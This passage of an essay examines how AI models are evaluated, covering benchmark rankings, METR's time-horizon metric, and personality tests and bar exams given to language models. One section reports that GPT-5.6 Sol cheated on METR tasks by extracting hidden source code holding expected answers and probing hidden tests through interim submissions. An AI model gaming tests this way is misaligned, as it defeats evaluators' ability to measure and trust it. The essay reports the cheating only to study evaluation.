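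This can happen only because the tasks rank A and B differently. If A had won all three, no newcomer could have put B ahead. Hardt describes a general trade-off, drawn from voting theory, in which more varied tasks make a combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. He reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks would keep C from affecting the order of A and B, but it would assume that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another, which is the kind of assumption about levels that ranking was supposed to avoid.

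Finally, Hardt worries that people are running out of ways to judge models more capable than themselves. Models can judge one another, but they tend to favor their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of human judgments. But when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

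### A compass or a certificate

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that defenders and critics of benchmarks are often talking about different uses. A developer who wants to know whether a change improved a model needs something like a compass. The scores can all be too high, as long as better models score higher. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product needs something more like a certificate, so the scores themselves have to be accurate.

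If a rule required image classifiers to reach 75% on ImageNet, PNASNet would pass on the original test and fail on the new one. To say which result was right, someone would have to decide which images the product needed to recognize. But the two tests rank classifiers almost identically, so a developer could use either to choose a classifier to build on.

A developer who follows a misleading score wastes some time and money, but a wrong decision to release a system can harm people who had no part in the testing. A company can run a pilot before it commits, but Koyejo points out that a regulator often has to decide on evidence gathered in advance, from firms with a reason to optimize for whatever test the rule names. He also warns against relying too much on the ImageNet result, which shows only that a ranking can hold on a new, harder test. If some developers prepare for a test more than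 others, the ranking can be misleading.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat a benchmark result as the first step in a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose model A beats model B on ImageNet. If the test images are numerous, fairly sampled and independent of the models, A should also do better on more images of the same kind. The claim that A is better on other image benchmarks requires comparing the models on those benchmarks. The claim that A is better at image classification in general also requires an argument that ImageNet's classes, labels and scoring represent that task well. That argument is doubtful in places, since about 20% of ImageNet's images have only one label but could reasonably have more. A decision to use A requires further evidence, including that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and that it treats different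 groups fairly.

On this account, ImageNet supports conclusions about how models rank much better than conclusions about how well they perform, because the ranking carried over to other benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss a case where the reverse held, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives had turned out by age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best prediction of school grades scored only 0.19. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the winner changed more than half the time. The challenge therefore gave good evidence that every model predicted poorly, but weak evidence about which model was best.

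### Is an order enough for a measurement science?

A ranking that holds on new images is a repeatable result, and it let researchers compare classifiers from different years. However, it does not measure how much better one classifier is than another. PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original test and 28.2 on the new one, and an easier selection of images would give a different gap. An evaluation practice that preserves only the order of classifiers therefore falls short of a stable measurement science.

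The ImageNet study also found that scores on the two tests fall close to a straight line, so a score on one can be converted into an approximate score on the other. A classifier that scores 75% on the original test should score about 63% on the new one, which the ranking alone could not predict. Comparing results across years requires this kind of conversion, among other things. But the line doesn't show how well a classifier recognizes objects in general, because that depends on which objects and which pictures count.

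The conversion also depends on the classifiers being similar. Recht and colleagues could fit one line to more than 60 models because most were trained on the same images with similar methods. A language model trained much more for one test than the other could fall far from such a line.

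## METR's time horizon: measuring general ability with a fixed set of tasks

ImageNet tests one skill, but companies sell language models for coding, office work, research and almost anything else people do with text, so many buyers and regulators want a measure of general ability. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite set of tasks can provide one.

Raji and colleagues' two main examples are GLUE and ImageNet, which they call "samples of convenience". GLUE is a 2018 benchmark of "general language understanding". Its makers asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30, and cut the list mainly for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. The remaining eight or nine tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding a language requires. ImageNet's makers once described it as an attempt to map the whole world of objects, but in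 its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

Their objection is partly about sampling. An average over tasks estimates general ability only if the tester can say which tasks belong to the whole range and how much each kind counts. Suppose that model A solves 90% of coding tasks and 30% of office tasks, while model B solves 60% and 70%. Their scores depend on the mix:

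| Share of coding tasks in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | 42% | 68% |

Even the ranking changes with the mix of tasks. A test with 10,000 tasks instead of 100 would give more precise results for the tester's chosen mix, but it would not show which mix was right. Raji and colleagues make the same point when they say that adding more rooms would not solve the museum's problem.

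The mix of tasks also affects how progress looks on a chart. A model that acquires a skill gains 30 points if 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks need that skill, but only five points if five do. A sudden jump or a plateau in the scores may therefore reflect how the makers chose the tasks.

### Turning successes into hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to avoid this problem by using a unit from outside the test: the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length, in human time, of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

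METR assembled 170 software and research tasks. In one of the shortest, the model must identify which of four file names belongs to a certain type of file, which takes a person three seconds. In a much longer one, it must make a program for testing financial trades run about 30 times as fast, which takes a person eight hours.

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to try most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions.

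Each model then tried each task about eight times. METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. In its simplest form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon. If a model's horizon is 4 hours, it should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR's full formula raises *t/h* to a power, which it estimates separately for each model and which makes the curve steeper or flatter. In the simple version, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

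Some of METR's tasks are close variants of each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. This stops large families from dominating the result, but the weights don't measure how common each kind of task is in real work.

The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. A percentage score on a single test could not have compared models this far apart, because the weaker ones would have scored near zero on any test hard enough for the stronger ones.

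People often mistake the horizon for how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A doubled horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do twice as much of someone's job. Thomas Kwa, who helped lead the study, points out in a note for METR (2026) that a model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that helping it takes longer each time.

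### The suite ran short of long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, drawing on a report in The Decoder, reports that only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more.

New models soon reached that limit. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and, according to Metavert, an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warned on the chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

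On the simple curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon solves 50% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon solves 67%. On five such tasks, their expected scores differ by less than one task. Repeating the attempts would help little, because the tester still wouldn't know whether those five tasks were unusually easy or hard for their length.

Because the suite has so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on how the model does on shorter ones. METR (2026) showed this in March by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were better, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve extends further into the long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15%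 of the suite, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them. A few of the public tasks involved making programs faster or better-performing, which Opus 4.6 was especially good at.

METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR calculated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably include some whose length METR has overestimated, which would raise the horizons of the best models.

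### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

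| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules gives the measurement METR wanted. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

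To solve this, METR would have needed, as well as longer tasks, either tasks that were harder to cheat on or instructions that made the model less inclined to cheat. Cheating is a problem of test security, and it would arise even if METR had a perfect sample of the world's software work.

### The November extension

METR eventually added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on November 20, with a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models such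 as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

If those second-hand figures are right, the shortage of long tasks was temporary, since a 40-hour week is two and a half times the old 16-hour limit. But each extension takes more work than the last. If three people each needed 40 hours for a task, measuring its length would take 120 hours, so the 2,529 hours spent timing the original suite would cover only about 21 such tasks. METR can estimate the times instead, but that makes the unit less certain.

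### What an hour depends on

A suite that runs out of hard tasks needs more of them. A harder problem is that the horizon depends on which tasks METR chose, even for models well within the suite's range. The January update allows a direct check, because METR gave estimates for seven models on both the old suite and the new one:

| Model | Horizon on the 2025 suite | Horizon on the January 2026 suite |
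|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

As with ImageNet, the models kept the same order, but their measured horizons changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. Some of the change was random variation and a little came from new testing software, but METR attributes much of it to the tasks. It thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

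METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. The old and new task suites shared most of their tasks, so METR could link them better than most benchmark makers can link a test to its replacement. Even so, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The choice of subject makes a much larger difference. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

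A general time horizon depends on the mix of tasks in the suite, even though an hour is a fixed unit. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours on software and 4 minutes on screen-based tasks, a 60-fold gap, and its success follows the simple curve in each domain. If nine tenths of the suite is software, the model's average success rate falls to 50% at tasks of about 3 hours 14 minutes. It falls to 50% at 31 minutes if the shares are equal, and at 5 minutes if one tenth is software.

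The horizon can vary widely within programming too. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. A few weeks earlier, METR had used its main task suite to estimate the leading model's horizon at about 12 hours.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reanalysis called *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's curve ignores this variation and so describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. It estimates that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

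The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. METR's "one-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer an hour, but perhaps only a few minutes for someone who knows the project.

METR's best defense is that it cares more about the trend than about any single value. If every horizon were ten times too long, the doubling time would stay the same. The forecasts would still have a large error, because with a doubling every seven months, models would reach any given horizon about 23 months later than METR's chart suggests. The defense works only if the estimates for old and new models are off by about the same factor. The January revision lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those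 for GPT-5, which changed the growth rate.

Errors may also grow over time. Kwa says benchmark makers, including METR, mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. METR scores its tasks automatically, and developers can train models on anything a program can score. Models may therefore improve faster on tasks like METR's than on work that is harder to check.

### Could any set of tasks be representative?

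Even if METR keeps adding tasks, skeptics can argue that no suite could ever represent general ability. They are right as long as "general" is left undefined. This claim is stronger than the ones about missing tasks and shifting estimates, but it is easier to answer, because testers can define the range of tasks it covers.

The simplest way is to make a narrower claim. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend this when they call for benchmarks of concrete, well-scoped tasks. METR could call its result a horizon for self-contained software tasks that a program can score, measured in the hours a newcomer would need. It already comes close to this in its own explanations, but people usually share the chart with a more exciting description, "how long a task AI can do".

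METR has also tried a much narrower measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated horizons from $0 to $3,300. Using a single task avoids the question of how to weight different tasks. But the result doesn't show how agents would perform on other research, and even for this task, the estimate of what human work costs is very uncertain.

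A claim limited to the test's own tasks leaves open how well models do the work people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He concludes that the forecasts overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete, by a large and growing margin. This is good evidence against reading the horizon as a measure of research work in general, but it does not show that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks, which are tidier than the work Naam describes.

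A more ambitious reply is to define a wide range of tasks and sample from it. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. People in these occupations, which include law, nursing and accountancy, work mostly on computers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

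GDPval draws its tasks from a list of occupations, which answers much of the sampling objection. The list exists independently of AI, and critics can see which occupations were left out and how the rest are weighted. The public set has five tasks for each occupation, so a plain average gives a small occupation as much influence as a large one. Anyone can reweight the occupations by employment or wages, using official statistics, and see whether the ranking changes. Because humans judge the results, GDPval can also include work that a program can't score.

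But the list covers occupations, not the tasks within them, so GDPval's makers still had to find tasks that a professional could describe in writing and a model could finish in one attempt. Much of a lawyer's job is finding out what the client wants, and that work is already done by the time a task is written down. GDPval can support a claim about self-contained office tasks in 44 occupations, which is much broader than METR's claim but still narrower than a claim about "general ability".

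Defenders can reply that schools do the same thing. A history exam can include only a few questions from a subject with no limits, yet universities find the results useful. This works partly because exam boards publish a syllabus that limits what the exam covers and often sets the weight of each topic, which AI testers could also do. It also works because students who can answer the chosen questions have usually learned the neighboring topics in the same way, so a few answers are good evidence of what else they know. That is harder to copy with AI, because a model can be excellent at software and very poor at reading a screen.

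Models' performance on new kinds of task is partly predictable. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, and other studies have found that models strong on one capability test tend to be strong on others. These patterns help predict which model will do better on a new kind of task, but they are much less useful for predicting how well that model will do, as the gap between software and screen-based tasks shows.

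The November update tested models on some of the work that earlier suites left out. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are informative separately, but combining them into a single horizon would require METR to decide how much a useless research plan should count against hours of successful coding.

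The definition of a time horizon becomes ambiguous for very long tasks. Kwa notes that a three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR's suite had no tasks in which a model worked with a person over many exchanges. Adding three-year tasks would not settle the matter until METR had decided how much help the model may have.

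## Personality tests and professional exams: what human tests measure in a language model

METR measures tasks in hours of human work, but it assembled those tasks to test AI. Other researchers give language models tests that psychologists and examiners designed for people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on exams for lawyers and university applicants and compared them with human candidates' scores. Researchers have also given models intelligence tests and personality questionnaires.

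Human tests have decades of validity research and norms for interpreting scores, which AI benchmarks lack. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that neither carries over to a language model. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait. Their paper is the most detailed version of the argument from unlikeness, and its main example is personality testing.

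### How psychologists build a personality test

The Big Five Inventory-2 has 60 statements, such as "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". People rate their agreement with each one from 1 to 5. The theory behind the test describes personality using five traits: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low).

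Nobody can observe a trait directly, so psychologists write statements that people with more of the trait should agree with. They write the statements for a stated population, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and try them on a sample of it. Then they use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. If people who call themselves inventive also tend to call themselves curious, and neither answer correlates much with how tidy they say they are, the first two statements may reflect one trait. Psychologists drop or rewrite the statements that fit badly, and check the rest on people whose answers they haven't used yet. They can then use the scores to predict behavior in the same population.

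Sühr and colleagues object to giving the finished test to a language model for two reasons. First, the model does not belong to the population on which psychologists calibrated the test, so the links between statements and traits may not hold for it. Second, the trait itself may not exist in a model. Psychologists developed the idea of extraversion by watching people, who have bodies and social lives, and it is unclear what agreeing with "I like to go to parties" could show about a system that has neither.

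The second objection is much stronger. A school would not give the SAT, a US university entrance test, to six-year-olds, but six-year-olds still have reading ability, and a different test can measure it. But if models have no extraversion, no questionnaire can measure it.

### How a constant answer produces a typical personality

Most personality questionnaires include some reverse-scored statements. "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" counts against it, so the scorer turns a 5 on the second statement into a 1. If half the statements for each trait are reverse-scored, a model that answers 5 to every statement averages 3 on every trait. In the human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the five trait averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A researcher who looked only at the averages could conclude that the model had an ordinary human personality.

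In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-statement personality test to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Five of the models gave the same number every time.

To separate a trait from a habit of answering high or low, Meyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of statement. Let *F* be a respondent's average answer to the ordinary statements and *R* the average answer to the reversed ones, before any reverse-scoring. On a scale from 1 to 5,

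trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

| Respondent | *F* | *R* | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with average neuroticism | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Very anxious person | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Model that always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The first and last respondents have the same trait score, but only the last has a bias. In the study, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models on the five traits, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The bias was weaker in the ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, but Meyer and colleagues still consistently found more of it in them than in the average person.

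The bias can also make a bad test look reliable. If agreement with every statement on a test is scored as more of a trait, a model that favors high numbers will seem to answer consistently. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioral tasks, the models' answers looked highly consistent on tests with few or no reverse-scored statements. On balanced tests, their consistency fell to about zero, while people's answers remained fairly consistent.

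### What measurement invariance requires

To compare two groups on a trait, psychologists need a test that works the same way in both. They call this condition measurement invariance, and check for it between men and women, speakers of different languages, and people of different generations. Sühr and colleagues use the standard definition:

F(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ*)

*X* is the answer to a test item, *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is the respondent's true level of the trait, and *g* is the respondent's group. *F* gives the probability that the answer is at or below each possible value, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation means that once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answer any better.

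Suppose 70% of moderately extraverted people in one country say they like parties, but only 40% of equally extraverted people do in another, where parties are formal and dull. The item fails the condition, and a comparison using it would make the second country look less extraverted than it is. The test would still be invariant if one country were far more extraverted than the other, as long as equally extraverted people in both countries answered alike.

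Researchers can't observe the trait *ξ*, so they test for invariance indirectly. In a common model, each answer equals a constant plus *λξ* plus random noise, where the factor loading *λ* measures how strongly the trait affects the answer to that item. If the loadings differ between groups, the test isn't invariant.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with the statement about being inventive. The human loadings come from a published sample of 470 people. To get the model's loadings, they gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times, with a setting that lets its answers vary.

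| Trait | Loading in people | Loading in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to the statement and about 6% in GPT-4's, and none of GPT-4's loadings for the statement reaches the usual cutoff of 0.3. The statement therefore can't measure GPT-4's open-mindedness, whether the problem is its wording or the idea that GPT-4 has such a trait.

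This demonstration uses one statement, and its design limits what it can show. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time. The variation also came from one model answering repeatedly, whereas the human data came from different people. One person's answers on 100 different days would vary with mood and attention, and might not show the Big Five pattern either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also report that other ways of producing variation, such as telling the model to play different characters, did not yield invariance.

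Studies with other designs mostly had similar results. Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent and still found that the test worked differently in models and people. But *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found a partial exception when comparing people with models that imitated them. When the models received only demographic facts about each person, two of the four grouped the statements under the five traits as people did. The other two did so only after the researchers removed some statements, and one of these failed the check altogether when it received different information.

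Similar grouping is a weaker condition than the equation above, because the loadings can still differ. Even full invariance would not prove that a model has a personality, because a model trained on a lot of human writing might reproduce the pattern of people's answers without having the traits that cause that pattern in people.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Professional exams avoid some of these problems because their questions have right answers. The best-known example is the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. In 2023 OpenAI said that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test-takers. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, published by Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who ran the test, reported a score of 75% against a human average of 68%.

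The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 90th-percentile figure matched a chart from Illinois for its February exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
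|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume the scores follow a bell curve. VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion.

A percentile depends on the comparison group, for people as much as for models, so this part of the dispute is about a poor choice of group and has little bearing on whether the exam suits a model. The number of correct answers was much more reliable. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section with GPT-4 and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original 75.7%. A bare prompt lowered the score to 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples raised it to 79.5%. The essay score is more doubtful, because the lawyers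 who graded GPT-4's essays did not report using a formal rubric or having any training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's.

Even an accurate score would leave open how well GPT-4 can do legal work. Martínez notes that the exam is an imperfect guide to a human lawyer's competence, and that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam as an open-book one, because it had absorbed so much text in training. Sühr and colleagues mention that a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. There is little reason to test people for this fault, because few candidates who know the law would invent a precedent. The incident shows that an exam can miss a weakness that matters more in models than in people, though it does not show that the lawyers trusted AI because of its exam results.

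### Questions that are hard for people and for models

If an exam measures the same ability in people and models, the same questions should tend to be hard for both. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on four sets of questions whose difficulty for people was known from real exams or trials. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty for models from the pattern of the models' right and wrong answers. A correlation of 1 between the two measures of difficulty would mean that people and models ranked the questions identically.

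| Questions | Correlation between human and model difficulty | All questions: share that 90% of models solved | Hardest third for people: share that 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT math | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, the questions that people found hardest were only slightly harder for models than the rest. This weakens any claim that a model with a doctor's score has a doctor's pattern of knowledge. But the correlation between human and model difficulty could hardly have been high, because nearly all the models solved the same three quarters of the questions, so those questions varied little in difficulty for models. Models also rarely failed questions that people found easy. Of the third that people found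 easiest, no more than 1.3% were answered wrongly by most models in any of the four question sets.

Agreement can be closer on harder material. *RIDE* (2025) compared ratings of how hard math problems are for people with the accuracy of models and found a correlation of about −0.52, so models tended to be less accurate on the problems rated harder. This correlation is far too weak for one measure to replace the other.

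Part of the mismatch may come from how models learn. They are trained to predict the next word of a text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of this training and found that models do better when the task, the question or the correct answer is a common one. For example, decoding the rot-13 cipher means moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The steps are the same for an everyday sentence as for a string of unrelated words, but a model is more likely to get the everyday sentence right. People may also find a familiar phrase easier, because they can guess the ending, but someone who knows the rule can decode an odd message letter by letter.

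McCoy and colleagues conclude that we should evaluate language models as a distinct kind of system. Their finding is a problem for testing models with human exams, because exam writers have no reason to control how common each answer is in a model's training text. But it also helps testers predict which questions a model will get wrong. A tester could write pairs of questions that need the same steps, one with a common answer and one with an uncommon answer, then measure the difference in accuracy for each new model.

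### Why models might still be measurable

The evidence against giving human tests to models is strong for personality tests and moderate for exams. It would show that models can't be measured at all only if human tests were the only way to measure them. Sühr and colleagues reject that premise and call for tests designed for AI. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too early that models have no lasting dispositions. Their study suggests that models have at least one, since each model's bias toward high or low answers was stable within the same type of test.

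Measurement invariance between people and models matters only for comparing the two on a trait. Comparing models with each other requires a test that works the same way in every model, and Sühr and colleagues doubt that MMLU does. A model's total score depends on the mix of subjects. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry, so extra training on legal texts can raise the total far more than extra training on chemistry, though neither makes a model more intelligent in general.

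Researchers can check for such failures. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for test questions whose difficulty changed in another language, after allowing for overall differences. On MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems, an average of 48.3% of questions failed the check against English across ten languages. On MMLU, 31.8% failed. These results are a problem for anyone who compares scores across languages, but researchers got them by applying the psychologists' method to models, and they identify which questions need attention.

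#### Tests written for AI

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recommended this approach before today's chatbots existed. It pointed out that programmers can study a human intelligence test, solve its puzzles themselves and build the solutions into a program. It proposed borrowing psychologists' methods instead of their questions, and testing how well a system learns new skills.

More recent tests look for traits that models might actually have. Meyer and colleagues describe one in which a model rates more than 100,000 words, and its general tendency to give high or low ratings is separated from its reactions to particular words. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that even a questionnaire designed for language models can fail, because models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behavior. So a test designed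 for AI still needs its own evidence of validity.

#### Lessons from testing other species

Psychologists have long tested minds that cannot take an ordinary exam. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies their experience to AI. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When babies watched a puppet show instead, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall.

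Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Researchers made image classifiers view pictures through a simulated retina, then altered a picture of a cat until the classifiers called it a dog. The altered cat looked like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until we notice that they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from similar labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
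- Use different materials for each. People could recognize objects from small pieces of a photo but failed abruptly when the pieces got slightly smaller, while classifiers declined gradually. When researchers chose the pieces to suit the classifiers, these failed abruptly too.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't speak, perhaps because of their throats, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words but never mastered the grammar. Nine image classifiers did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Poor eyesight and restricted answers couldn't explain the failure, so Firestone thinks it reflected a real difference.

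Firestone's examples are image classifiers from before 2020, but his method also suits language models. It resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behavior, and it has the same weakness, since a defender can always blame the next failure on some untested limit. He answers that researchers should either run the experiment that removes the limit or argue that the limit makes no difference. They also need to test people, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of what humans can do.

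#### Reading an exam score as an exam score

The least ambitious reply is to claim only that GPT-4 answered about 76% of a set of bar-exam questions correctly. This doesn't require attributing a human trait to the model or comparing it with a reference group, and Martínez's replication supports it. Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks can rank models and help research, as long as nobody presents the ranking as a measurement of intelligence.

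A law firm would want to know more than a model's exam score, such as how often the model cites real cases correctly. The firm could test that directly, or check whether models with higher exam scores also make fewer citation errors. If they did, the exam would help the firm choose between models, whatever it measures in people.

### What testers would have to settle first

Sühr and colleagues list several problems that researchers must solve before they can build tests for AI the way psychologists build tests for people. They need to decide what counts as one test-taker. Personality studies have variously used a model, a model playing a certain character, and a single run. Researchers also need to define a representative sample of models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals.

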